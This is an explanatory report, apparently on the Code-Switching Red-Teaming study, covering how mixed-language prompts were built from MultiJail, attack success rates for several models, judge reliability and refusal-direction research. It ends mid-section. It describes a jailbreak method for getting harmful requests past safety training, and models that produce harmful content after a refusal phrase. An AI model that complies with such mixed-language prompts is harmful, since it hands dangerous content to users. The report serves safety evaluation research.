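# Code-Switching Red-Teaming (CSRT): mixed-language prompts as a test of language model safety

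## What is code-switching red-teaming, and how are its queries made?

Code-switching red-teaming (CSRT) tests whether a language model still behaves safely when a harmful request mixes several languages. The name also refers to a public set of 315 test queries, which mix up to ten languages in a single sentence. Haneul Yoo, Yongjin Yang and Hwaran Lee, researchers at KAIST and NAVER AI Lab, introduced both in *CSRT* in June 2024. Each query tests whether the model can understand the mixed sentence and whether it then answers safely.

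### Safety training, red-teaming and code-switching

A large language model picks up its languages during pre-training, when it learns to predict text from a huge collection, mostly from the web. Pre-training doesn't teach it to refuse requests, so developers add safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful ones. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

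Red-teaming means testing a model with prompts designed to draw out unsafe behaviour, so that its developers can fix the faults. People or another language model can write these prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the model's safety training.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* that models learn many languages in pre-training, while most work on safety training had concentrated on English. A model may therefore understand a request in Bengali quite well but have had little training in refusing one.

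Code-switching, which some papers call code-mixing, is the use of two or more languages in one conversation or sentence. It is common among people who share more than one language. A speaker can switch between sentences, as in "I finished the report. Ahora voy a comer" (Spanish for "now I'm going to eat"), or within one, as in "Mañana I have to call my sister". A model could process each sentence in a single language when the switch falls between sentences, but not when it falls within one, because the meaning then depends on words from both languages.

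One language, which linguists call the matrix language, usually supplies the grammar of a mixed sentence, including the word order, the endings and most of the small connecting words. Speakers in Hong Kong, for example, commonly put English words into Cantonese sentences. In the sentence about the sister, English is the matrix language and Spanish contributes one word.

### MultiJail and the Sandwich Attack

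CSRT makes its queries from the prompts in MultiJail, a dataset that Deng and colleagues built. They began with 15 harmful English prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, which they translated with Google Translate for a pilot in 30 languages. They then added 300 prompts by taking the opening sentence of selected conversations in a red-teaming dataset published by Anthropic. Native speakers translated all 315 prompts into nine languages, and a separate group of native speakers checked a sample of the translations, with a target pass rate above 97%. With the English originals, the dataset has 3,150 prompts.

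Deng and colleagues chose the nine languages by how much text each has in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages on which most models train. They classed Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, which each make up more than 1% of the archive, as high-resource. Arabic, Korean and Thai each make up between 0.1% and 1%. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each make up less than 0.1% and are low-resource, meaning that little text is available for training. Requests in low-resource languages drew unsafe answers about three times as often as those in high-resource ones. Every MultiJail prompt, though, is in a single language.

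Upadhayay and Behzadan (2024), in *Sandwich attack*, reported that developers had by then patched the weaknesses that plain translation exposed. They instead put several languages into one prompt, writing a series of questions, each in a different low-resource language, with only one harmful question among them. They tried 50 harmful questions on models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each question is a complete sentence in its own language, so the prompt switches languages between sentences. The harmful question is surrounded by both other languages and unrelated questions, and either could contribute to an unsafe answer.

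Yoo and colleagues saw a need for a test that mixed languages at the word level. Multilingual benchmarks covered languages one at a time, so each new language needed a new dataset, and none measured whether a model could follow text that switches between languages. Existing collections of code-switched text paired English with one other language, such as Hindi or Mandarin, and covered only narrow tasks.

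They also objected to the cost of human translation, but they overstated their case by writing that all existing multilingual red-teaming datasets relied on manual work by native speakers. MultiJail did, whereas Upadhayay and Behzadan had used Google's translation service.

### From ten translations to one sentence

CSRT queries are made in two steps. The first is to produce the same request in ten languages. For the 315 published queries, MultiJail already provided each request in English and nine translations, and each request serves as the seed for one mixed query.

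In step two, Yoo and colleagues gave all ten versions to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, and told it to write one query whose tokens switch among all ten languages. (A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads as one unit.) They included a standard definition of code-switching, which requires the mixture to be "consistent with the syntax and phonology of each variety". They gave no other instructions, so they did not name a matrix language or ask GPT-4o to keep every part of the request.

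In a harmless example invented for this report, the seed query "Where can I buy fresh bread and milk near the station tomorrow morning?" could become the mixed-language query "Where posso mua 新鲜的 빵 and দুধ ใกล้ المحطة sesuk asubuhi?"

| Word | Language | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Where | English | where |
| posso | Italian | can I |
| mua | Vietnamese | buy |
| 新鲜的 (xīnxiān de) | Chinese | fresh |
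| 빵 (ppang) | Korean | bread |
| and | English | and |
| দুধ (dudh) | Bengali | milk |
| ใกล้ (klai) | Thai | near |
| المحطة (al-mahatta) | Arabic | the station |
| sesuk | Javanese | tomorrow |
| asubuhi | Swahili | morning |

The query follows English word order throughout, so English is the matrix language even though only two of the eleven words are English. The query keeps all of the seed's content. A reader needs some knowledge of all ten languages to recover the whole question, although someone who knew six or seven could guess much of it.

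The method works only if the generator can write code-switched text. Yoo and colleagues cite earlier research in which two older multilingual models, BLOOMZ and Flan-T5-XXL, could not do this in South-East Asian languages. They describe CSRT as fully automated, which is true of step two, but the published queries depend on the work of MultiJail's human translators. They also tried a variant in which a language model does the translating.

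### What the 315 queries contain

GPT-4o did not always use all ten languages. The average query contains 7.83, with a spread of 2.19 (presumably the standard deviation). Short requests may explain part of the shortfall, since a seven-word question cannot include ten languages. English accounts for 20.9% of the tokens, and each of the other nine languages for between 7.5% and 10.4%. All six sample queries in the paper's appendix begin with an English word, and their word order often stays close to English, so English is probably the closest thing most of these sentences have to a matrix language.

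The language figures look approximate. GPT-4o helped label the words in the printed samples, and several it marked as Javanese, such as *yang* and *untuk*, are standard Indonesian. If similar labelling produced the averages, some of the Javanese share is Indonesian, which Deng and colleagues class as medium-resource. The queries would then contain somewhat less low-resource text than reported.

For the subject matter, Yoo and colleagues merged MultiJail's 18 tags into six categories of harm:

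| Category | Count |
|---|---|
| Violent crime | 183 |
| Non-violent crime | 111 |
| Bias | 51 |
| Undesired information (personal data, conspiracy theories, misinformation) | 39 |
| Hate speech | 38 |
| Unethical behaviour, such as lying or cheating | 30 |

These counts add up to 452, more than the 315 requests, because one request can carry several tags. For example, a threat against a named group could count under both violent crime and hate speech. Each category's figure also appears to be the sum of its tag counts, since the six tags under violent crime add up to exactly 183. A request with two violent-crime tags therefore probably counts twice, so the share of requests that concern violent crime may be lower than 58% (183 out of 315).

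The first version of the paper states that the researchers did not post-process, regenerate or filter GPT-4o's output. The dataset therefore contains GPT-4o's only attempt at each query, including any whose meaning differs from that of its seed query.

The printed samples suggest that GPT-4o sometimes repeated or omitted words when it mixed the languages. One sample has the word for "jokes" three times, in three languages, and another has both "you" and "can" twice. Such repetition makes a sentence clumsy without changing the request much. Omissions matter more because they can change what is being asked. One mixed version leaves out the asker's reason for wanting something, which the seed includes, and another leaves out the word "illegal". If GPT-4o had left the Thai and Arabic words out of the bread sentence, it would still read as a question about shopping, but nobody could tell that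 the bread had to be near the station.

Lost meaning can distort a test result in either direction. If the query no longer contains the harmful part of the request, a harmless answer isn't evidence that the model is safe, and an irrelevant answer may be due to the query rather than the model's grasp of languages. But if the missing word would have prompted a refusal, the model becomes more likely to answer, and the language mixing will seem to have caused a change that was due to the deletion.

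Yoo and colleagues respond to concerns about quality by pointing to the "inherent incompleteness" of code-switching texts. This is not a good defence, because people who code-switch generally produce whole, grammatical sentences, and the definition given to GPT-4o requires the same. It would have been better to translate all 315 mixed queries back into English, without looking at the seeds, and count how many still made the same request. The first version of the paper reports no such check, so the share of damaged queries is unknown.

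### Three versions of the paper

The June 2024 preprint presents CSRT mainly as a dataset, and its full title ends with that word. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, the retitled revision dated 2 November 2024, describes CSRT as a general framework that produced the 315 queries and that other researchers can use with new seed queries or other languages. Yoo, Yang and Lee presented the revised paper at a workshop on red-teaming generative AI at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

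The workshop paper also tests how well models understand harmless mixed-language questions. The authors took 30 general-knowledge questions in each of ten subjects from MMMLU, a multilingual exam set from OpenAI, and mixed the languages by the same procedure. They scored whether a response addressed the question, not whether it was correct.

However, four of the ten languages changed: German, Japanese, Portuguese and Hindi replaced Vietnamese, Arabic, Thai and Javanese. On the scale that Deng and colleagues used, German, Japanese and Portuguese are high-resource and Hindi is medium-resource, whereas the four they replaced include only one high-resource language and one low-resource language. The choice of languages alone therefore makes the harmless mixtures easier, and any comparison of comprehension between harmless and harmful queries has to allow for that.

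*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2025) appeared in its final version in July 2025, in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in Vienna. Its abstract matches the workshop paper's, including the framework. The main results predate the final version. The June preprint and the workshop paper report the same figures for attacks, refusals and comprehension, and Yoo, Yang and Lee ran the commercial models behind those figures in May and June 2024.

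## How much more often did models answer unsafely?

In 2024, Yoo and colleagues tested the mixed queries on ten models, which newer ones have since replaced. The three commercial models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The other seven were open models, which anyone can download: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, three of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5, and two models from the French company Mistral. The paper gives a full comparison for six of the ten. On average, those six gave unsafe answers to 14.2% of the requests in English and 30.4% in mixed form.

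Yoo and colleagues also ran the same requests in English, Chinese, Korean and Javanese, using MultiJail's translations. They built their own version of the Sandwich Attack, putting two harmless questions before each harmful request and two after it. The harmless questions came from existing question sets in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They set the temperature to 0, so each model always picked the most likely next token.

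### One response can be both a refusal and an attack success

GPT-4o was also the judge model, meaning the model that scores the other models' responses. It received each prompt, an English translation of the prompt, and the response, and gave three scores between 0 and 1. These scores produce three measures:

- The attack success rate is the share of queries that draw an unsafe response.
- The refusal rate is the share of responses that contain a refusal phrase, such as "I cannot assist with that".
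- The comprehension score is the share of responses that are relevant to what the user asked. A relevant refusal counts as understood.

The judge scored refusal and attack success separately. If a model apologises, says it can't help and then gives the dangerous details anyway, the response scores 1 on both.

On the English requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate was 99.18% and its attack success rate was 13.65%. These add up to 112.83%, so at least 12.8% of its responses counted as both refusals and attack successes. That means at least 94% of the English responses counted as attack successes also contained a refusal. On the mixed queries, its refusal rate fell to 54.18% and its attack success rate rose to 26.03%. These add up to less than 100%, so we can't tell from them how many of the unsafe responses also contained a refusal.

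Yoo and colleagues report that 19.7% of the smaller Llama 3's responses contained a refusal phrase and still delivered harmful content. This figure is probably for CSRT, since it exceeds the model's 16.28% attack success rate on the English requests. If so, 13.9% of the mixed queries drew an unsafe answer with no refusal, against at most 3.5% of the English ones. Such answers would then have increased at least fourfold, while the attack success rate only doubled.

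The scoring rule also affects the English baseline. When Deng and colleagues ran the same 315 English requests in 2023, they counted two unsafe responses from ChatGPT (0.63%) and three from GPT-4 (0.95%). Yoo and colleagues reported 15.43% for a later version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and 13.65% for GPT-4o. Much of the difference is probably because Deng and colleagues told their judge to count any refusal as safe, though the model versions also changed. Attack success rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

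### Results for six models

| Model | English | Javanese | Sandwich Attack | CSRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.43% | 19.01% | 21.46% | 29.52% |
| GPT-4o | 13.65% | 21.02% | 22.08% | 26.03% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27% | 8.89% | 7.25% | 3.18% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.28% | 28.59% | 31.90% | 33.63% |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.45% | 41.11% | 45.88% | 46.74% |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.13% | 37.17% | 39.16% | 43.17% |
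| Average | 14.2% | 26.0% | 28.0% | 30.4% |

The labels 8B and 7B mean 8 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The averages are not in the paper but follow from its figures.

CSRT has the highest attack success rate for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet. But translating the requests into Javanese, without mixing languages, raises the average rate by 11.8 points, nearly three quarters of the 16.2-point rise from English to CSRT.

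### The 46.7% figure

The abstract of *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* gives the main result as "46.7% more attacks than standard attacks in English", which the first version calls a relative increase. The table doesn't support that figure. A rise from 14.2% to 30.4% is a relative increase of about 114%, and the smallest increases among the six models, for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are both about 91%.

One possible explanation, though only a guess, is that Yoo and colleagues divided the English average by the CSRT average instead of the reverse. That gives 0.467, meaning models gave 46.7% as many unsafe answers in English as on CSRT. They may instead have mistakenly used Qwen's attack success rate on CSRT, 46.74%, which rounds to the same number.

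The table leaves out four of the ten models: the larger Llama 3, the two larger Qwens and Mistral's Mixtral. If their average attack success rate in English was 15%, close to that of the other six, their average on CSRT would have to be about 8% to bring the ten-model increase down to the abstract's 46.7%. Mixing the languages would then have to roughly halve their attack success rate, which seems very unlikely. The abstract probably understates the effect, and "roughly doubled" is a better description of the six-model results.

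### Which differences are larger than chance?

A different set of 315 harmful requests would have given somewhat different rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies from one sample to another. If a share *p* of *n* responses is unsafe, it is

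√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For GPT-4o, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points in English and 2.5 points on CSRT. The standard error of the difference between two independent rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(1.9² + 2.5²), or about 3.1 points. The difference is 12.4 points, about 3.9 standard errors. Researchers usually regard a difference of more than about two standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance alone.

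The table below shows the same calculation for all six models. Each cell gives the CSRT rate minus the other rate, in percentage points, with the number of standard errors in brackets.

| Model | CSRT minus English | CSRT minus Javanese | CSRT minus Sandwich Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +14.1 (4.3) | +10.5 (3.1) | +8.1 (2.3) |
| GPT-4o | +12.4 (3.9) | +5.0 (1.5) | +4.0 (1.2) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +1.9 (1.6) | −5.7 (3.0) | −4.1 (2.3) |
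| Llama 3 (8B) | +17.4 (5.1) | +5.0 (1.4) | +1.7 (0.5) |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | +26.3 (7.3) | +5.6 (1.4) | +0.9 (0.2) |
| Mistral (7B) | +25.0 (7.1) | +6.0 (1.5) | +4.0 (1.0) |

CSRT clearly draws more unsafe answers than English prompts do from every model except Claude 3 Sonnet. The evidence that it draws more than plain Javanese is weaker, because only GPT-3.5 shows a clear increase on its own. Four other models show increases of five or six points, though, and that consistency is some evidence of a real difference.

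It is not established that CSRT does better than the Sandwich Attack. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet both show differences of 2.3 standard errors, but in opposite directions, and the differences for the other four models could easily be due to chance. Averaged over all six models, CSRT is ahead by 2.4 points, which is only about 1.7 standard errors even if the six sets of responses are treated as independent. Yoo and colleagues write that CSRT "significantly outperforms" existing multilingual techniques, which is too strong a claim for this comparison.

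These calculations treat the responses to different versions of a request as independent, but they aren't, because every version starts from the same 315 requests. Miller recommends comparing scores request by request, which gives a smaller standard error if a model tends to fail on the same requests in both versions. GPT-4o's scores on CSRT and the Sandwich Attack would need a correlation of roughly 0.65 for the 4-point difference to reach two standard errors. Anyone with the individual scores could check whether they are that correlated.

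Some of the published rates don't correspond to a whole number of responses out of 315. GPT-4o's 22.08% on the Sandwich Attack, for example, would be 69.6 responses. Either the averages include scores between 0 and 1, or some responses are missing. Miller notes that the simple formula overstates the error when scores can be fractions, so partial scores would make the differences slightly more certain than they look here.

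Repeating each query would help as well. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that averaging over repeated answers can cut the error of a paired comparison on a 164-question coding test to between a quarter and a half of the original. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't replace repetition, because it hides how a model's answers would vary in normal use. That setting probably didn't create the overall pattern, though. When Deng and colleagues repeated their ChatGPT test with random sampling, the average unsafe rate in the nine non-English languages rose only from 10.19% to 11.44%, and low-resource languages still had the highest rate.

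### Why did Claude 3 do better?

Yoo and colleagues also tested the other two Claude 3 models, Haiku (the smallest of the three) and Opus (the most capable).

| Model | English | Korean | Javanese | Sandwich Attack | CSRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.38% | 9.80% | 11.32% | 7.87% | 9.04% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.27% | 13.40% | 8.89% | 7.25% | 3.18% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.27% | 7.81% | 6.51% | 5.93% | 3.21% |

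All three models had low rates, but Haiku answered unsafely almost four times as often on CSRT's mixed-language queries as on English ones, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors. The increases for Sonnet and Opus could be due to chance. Sonnet's highest rate was in Korean, about four times its rate on the mixed-language queries.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that Claude 3 had already seen the test prompts in training (data contamination). This is plausible because nearly all of MultiJail's requests come from Anthropic's own data. It would also fit Claude's very low rates of unsafe answers in English.

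This explanation is less convincing for the mixed queries. Anthropic's prompts were in English, and if training on them didn't protect Sonnet from Korean translations, it isn't obvious why that training would protect it from a mixture of ten languages. The English words might have helped Sonnet recognise the request, but they make up only about a fifth of each mixture. The data was also public, so other developers could have trained on it.

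Alternatively, Sonnet may have treated the strange-looking text itself as suspicious. In the one Sonnet response that the paper prints, the model refuses to act as an unconstrained AI system, although the query contains no such request. Sonnet may have mistaken the mixed-language text for a familiar type of jailbreak, but one response is very weak evidence. New seed queries from outside Anthropic's data could separate the two explanations. If Sonnet still did well on them, contamination would be an unlikely cause.

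### Harm categories and model size

Yoo and colleagues break the results down by type of harm for GPT-3.5 only:

| Category | Count | English | CSRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 38 | 0.00% | 7.63% |
| Bias | 51 | 1.96% | 17.06% |
| Violent crime | 183 | 18.52% | 32.13% |
| Non-violent crime | 111 | 24.32% | 30.45% |
| Unethical behaviour | 30 | 20.00% | 29.33% |
| Undesired information | 39 | 7.69% | 15.13% |

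The rate of unsafe responses rises in all six categories. Among those where a ratio can be calculated from the paper's figures, bias has the largest relative increase, from 1.96% to 17.06%. Yoo and colleagues emphasise that mixing languages weakened safety on topics such as bias and hate speech, where earlier multilingual attacks had drawn few unsafe responses.

But the counts are small. Unsafe responses rose from one to about nine for bias, and from none to about three for hate speech. By the same calculation as before, only the increases for bias (2.7 standard errors) and violent crime (3.0) are unlikely to be due to chance. CSRT also isn't the strongest attack in every category. The Sandwich Attack reached 35.41% on unethical behaviour, compared with 29.33% for CSRT.

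To test the effect of model size, Yoo and colleagues compared models within the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to the mixed-language queries, refused more often and understood the queries better. The researchers call this a scaling law, a term that usually means a formula relating a model's performance to its size, data or computing power. Seven models, with only two sizes in two of the families, are too few to establish one. The comparison also lacks English results for the larger models, so it's unclear whether greater size reduces the extra risk from mixing languages or just makes a model safer in every language.

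### Can GPT-4o judge the responses reliably?

GPT-4o generated the queries, was one of the models tested, and scored the answers, including its own. This could distort comparisons between GPT-4o and other models, for example if the mixed-language queries it generated are unusually easy for it to follow.

As the judge, GPT-4o might also be lenient towards its own responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) cites several studies in which judge models favoured their own answers, but points out that the usual measure doesn't separate bias from quality, since a judge's own answers may really be better. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test for newer models, found no strong pattern of judges scoring their own model family more leniently on safety. If GPT-4o was equally lenient towards its English and mixed-language answers, the bias would have little effect on the comparison between them. It would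 matter more for GPT-4o's apparent advantage over GPT-3.5 on CSRT, which is only 3.5 points and within sampling error.

To check GPT-4o's judgments, one author scored 120 responses by hand, 12 from each of the ten models. The reported agreement between the two was 90.4 for attack success, 86.1 for refusal and 92.5 for comprehension. Llama Guard, a guardrail model from Meta, matched the human scores less closely on attack success, at 61.0. The paper labels these figures as correlations. The 90.4 can't be a percentage of matching verdicts, since 108 matches out of 120 would give 90.0% and 109 would give 90.8%.

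This is useful evidence, but all 120 responses were answers to CSRT queries. The main result compares CSRT with English, and nobody checked the judge on the English responses. Twelve responses per model are also too few to tell whether the judge's accuracy varied between models.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show why this matters. Suppose the true share of unsafe responses is *a*. If the judge correctly flags a share *t* of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share *f* of the safe ones, the measured attack success rate will on average be

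*t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

Two attacks can therefore have the same true success rate but different measured rates, because the judge makes different mistakes on them. Suppose 15% of responses are unsafe for both English and mixed-language prompts, and the judge catches 90% of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the safe responses to English prompts and 10% of the safe responses to mixed-language prompts, the measured rates will be 15.2% for English and 22.0% for CSRT.

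Automated judges may raise more false alarms on unusual prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people considered 78% of them harmless. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. But those judges were specialised safety classifiers, not GPT-4o. Some of the attacks also made many attempts and kept the response a judge scored as most harmful, which tends to select for the judge's mistakes, whereas CSRT makes one attempt per query. CSRT's judge also had an English translation of each query, and the models mostly replied in English, so the judge rarely had to interpret mixed-language text.

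Judging errors could explain GPT-4o's whole increase over English only if the judge wrongly flagged about 15 more of every 100 safe responses on the mixed queries than on the English ones, assuming it caught unsafe responses equally well in both. That would be hard to reconcile with the author's check. But an imbalance of about five in every 100 could produce GPT-4o's 4-point difference between CSRT and the Sandwich Attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack. For CSRT, that would mean having people score a sample of English, Javanese and Sandwich Attack responses as well as the mixed-language ones, preferably without knowing which kind of prompt produced each response.

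## Which features of the mixture matter, and why might safety training fail on it?

Compared with English queries, CSRT's contain more languages, some of them scarce in training data, and are harder to understand. In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo and colleagues examined the number and scarcity of the languages through ablations, experiments that vary one part of a method to see how much it contributes.

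### More languages and scarcer languages

For each of the 315 requests, GPT-4o wrote a separate mixed query from every possible set of two, four, six, eight or ten of the ten languages. There are 45 pairs, 210 sets of four, 210 sets of six, 45 sets of eight and one set of ten. These 511 sets gave 160,965 queries (315 × 511). The researchers tested the queries on GPT-4o and Llama 3 (8B).

Both models gave more unsafe answers as the number of languages rose, with the highest rates at ten. Even two-language mixtures drew more unsafe answers than single-language requests. The paper graphs these trends without giving the rates, so it is hard to judge the size of each increase.

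Every language appears equally often among the sets of a given size, so larger sets don't contain a higher proportion of low-resource languages, which makes the comparison between sizes fairly sound. But the researchers counted the languages they gave GPT-4o, not the ones it used. When given all ten, it used 7.83 on average, so the "eight" and "ten" conditions probably differ by fewer than two languages.

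To test the effect of using lower-resource languages, Yoo and colleagues kept the number of languages at six and weighted each one: 0 for English, 1 for high-resource, 2 for medium-resource and 3 for low-resource. Attack success rose with the sum of the weights, which ranges from 7 to 15. English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean, for example, score 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 7. The only set that scores 15 is Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

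Part of this trend could come from removing English rather than from adding scarcer languages, because any set that scores 7 or 8 must include English and no set that scores 14 or 15 can include it. Comparing only the sets without English would help to separate the two effects, and the queries for that already exist. Linguistic distance may matter as well as scarcity. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites work by Song and colleagues in which the effect of mixing also depended on that distance.

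### Machine translation weakens the queries a little

Yoo and colleagues also tried a version without human translations. A language model received only the English request, translated it into the nine other languages and then mixed them.

| Model | Attack success, human translation | Attack success, machine translation | Comprehension, human translation | Comprehension, machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
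| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.52% | 22.70% | 65.40% | 79.37% |
| GPT-4o | 26.03% | 23.46% | 67.22% | 87.30% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.18% | 3.17% | 80.25% | 89.94% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 33.63% | 31.78% | 78.11% | 84.31% |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 46.74% | 41.11% | 85.14% | 85.14% |
| Mistral (7B) | 43.17% | 35.27% | 70.18% | 82.15% |

On average, the machine-translated version keeps about three quarters of CSRT's increase over English, so anyone with a set of English requests can build a similar test without hiring translators. The rate fell for five of the six models and barely changed for Claude 3 Sonnet. However, the falls for GPT-4o (2.6 points) and Llama 3 (1.9 points) are each less than one standard error.

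The researchers suggest that human translators used slang and jargon, which describe harmful things indirectly, whereas machine translation used formal, direct words that a model can easily recognise as harmful. The comprehension scores fit this idea, as five of the six models scored higher on the machine-translated queries. But the instructions for generating the queries also differed, because only the machine version required each token to be in a different language. The slang explanation remains a guess until someone mixes machine translations under the original instructions.

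### Is the model failing to understand, or failing to refuse?

Yoo and colleagues propose that a model's safety in a language depends on its proficiency in that language, and that both decline as training text gets scarcer. They call this an "unintended correlation" between language resources and safety. The ablations are consistent with their proposal, but poor proficiency can either raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. The model may fail to detect that a request is harmful, or it may be too weak in the language to produce a harmful answer.

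The harmless exam questions described earlier show how much mixing languages affects comprehension by itself. Across the six models, the average comprehension score fell from 97.2% in English to 81.3% in mixed form. Every model still understood the mixtures better than plain Bengali, where the average was 71.5%. An appendix also reports the accuracy of the answers, which for GPT-4o fell from 89.43% in English to 70.90% in mixed form.

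Comprehension was 74.4% on the harmful mixtures, 6.9 points lower than on the harmless ones. The researchers' conclusion that unsafe content makes mixed text harder to understand is doubtful, because harmful requests also scored 4.3 points below harmless ones in plain English. That leaves only 2.6 points specific to mixing, and the harmless mixtures used an easier set of languages.

The judge also seems to have made mistakes. GPT-4o refused 99.18% of the English requests but scored only 89.05% on comprehension, even though a relevant refusal counts as comprehension. So at least a tenth of its English responses contained a refusal but failed the comprehension test. GPT-4o probably did not misunderstand that many plain English sentences.

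Dividing the attack success rate by the comprehension score gives a rough estimate of how often a model answered unsafely when it understood the request. This calculation, which does not appear in the paper, can separate understanding from safety.

| Model | English | Javanese | CSRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 28% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 35% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1% | 14% | 4% |
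| Llama 3 (8B) | 17% | 52% | 43% |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 23% | 60% | 55% |
| Mistral (7B) | 20% | 56% | 62% |
| Average | 15% | 41% | 41% |

This assumes that the judge scored every unsafe answer as understood. That is likely, because the scoring instructions reserve the top attack score for responses that fully answer the task, but it isn't certain, because the judge gave the two scores separately.

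After the adjustment for comprehension, CSRT still draws unsafe answers far more often than English, but on average no more often than Javanese. Llama 3 gave more unsafe answers to CSRT than to Javanese overall, but among the requests it understood, it answered a smaller share of the CSRT ones unsafely. So at least part of CSRT's advantage over Javanese may come from being easier to understand, perhaps because the mixtures contain English and other well-resourced languages. GPT-3.5 is the main exception, since it understood CSRT and Javanese queries about equally well and still answered CSRT unsafely far more often.

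Newer work also suggests that poor comprehension can hide weak safety. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Their average rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% to 52.7%. The models failed to produce a usable answer more often, but they did not refuse more often.

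Similarly, three of the models in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) never refused a Yoruba prompt, although they refused many English ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash had good comprehension and a low attack success rate in all three languages tested, so better comprehension doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. A low attack success rate should still be reported with a comprehension score or a count of deflections, as *TukaBench* (2026) recommends.

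Refusal rates alone can also be misleading for spoken prompts. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), switching between English and another language lowered the average refusal rate of models that take spoken input from 81.54% to 79.32%, while deflections rose from 2.00% to 3.67%. If every response was a refusal, a deflection or an unsafe answer, the rise in deflections accounts for about three quarters of the drop in refusals.

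### What happens to refusal inside the model?

Comprehension can't explain why models refuse fewer of the requests they do understand. Some researchers have looked for the reason in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, averaged these activations over harmful prompts and over harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction":

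*r* = average activation (harmful) − average activation (harmless).

Removing this direction from the activations makes a model stop refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse more. A direction calculated from English prompts worked in the other 13 languages, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai also worked across languages. Adding the English direction to Google's Gemma 2 reduced its compliance with harmful Yoruba prompts from 58% to 28%. These results are good evidence that the languages share a refusal mechanism, because changing the activations changed the behaviour.

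Wang and colleagues found that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside English. This weakens the signal for refusal, which helps explain why translated harmful requests get through. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups form tight, distinct clusters. Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful Yoruba prompts and only 3.5% of German ones. The researchers attribute this mismatch to Yoruba prompts that cluster tightly without separating well. Even so, the score is a poor guide to which languages are safe.

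The shared mechanism also has limits. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), refusal directions from English and Belarusian worked in almost all the languages tested, but those from Bashkir and Tajik did not reliably change refusals in any of them.

All of this concerns prompts written entirely in one language. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) comes closer to code-switching by translating only the harmful part of an English prompt, into 18 languages. Llama 3.1 (8B) failed to refuse 82% of these prompts when the harmful part was in Yoruba and 85% when it was in Zulu. The authors argue that the switch disrupts how the model identifies the language it is processing, but they did not test this, because their measurements of the model's internals used fully translated prompts. They also counted every response other than a refusal as a successful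 attack, so in some of these cases the model may have misunderstood the prompt.

### Do harmful words lose their influence?

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, examined mixed prompts directly. Each prompt combined English with one of ten other languages, with the other language supplying the grammar and about 60% of the content. On prompts about widely recognised harms, mixing raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 (8B) from 27.84% to 49.08%, of a Mistral model from 18.24% to 72.07%, and of a Phi model from 9.19% to 67.58%.

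These increases are large, but the comparison has no version of the prompts entirely in Hindi, Bengali or the other languages, so it can't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of moving away from English. The English and mixed rates may also come from different numbers of responses. Every English rate on these prompts corresponds to a whole number out of 74, but most of the mixed rates do not.

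To explain the increase, Banerjee and colleagues estimated how strongly each word in a prompt influenced the response, using a technique called integrated gradients. They ranked the words by influence and gave each a score of 1 divided by its rank. "Saliency drift" is the change in that score:

drift = 1 / (rank in English) − 1 / (rank in the mixed prompt).

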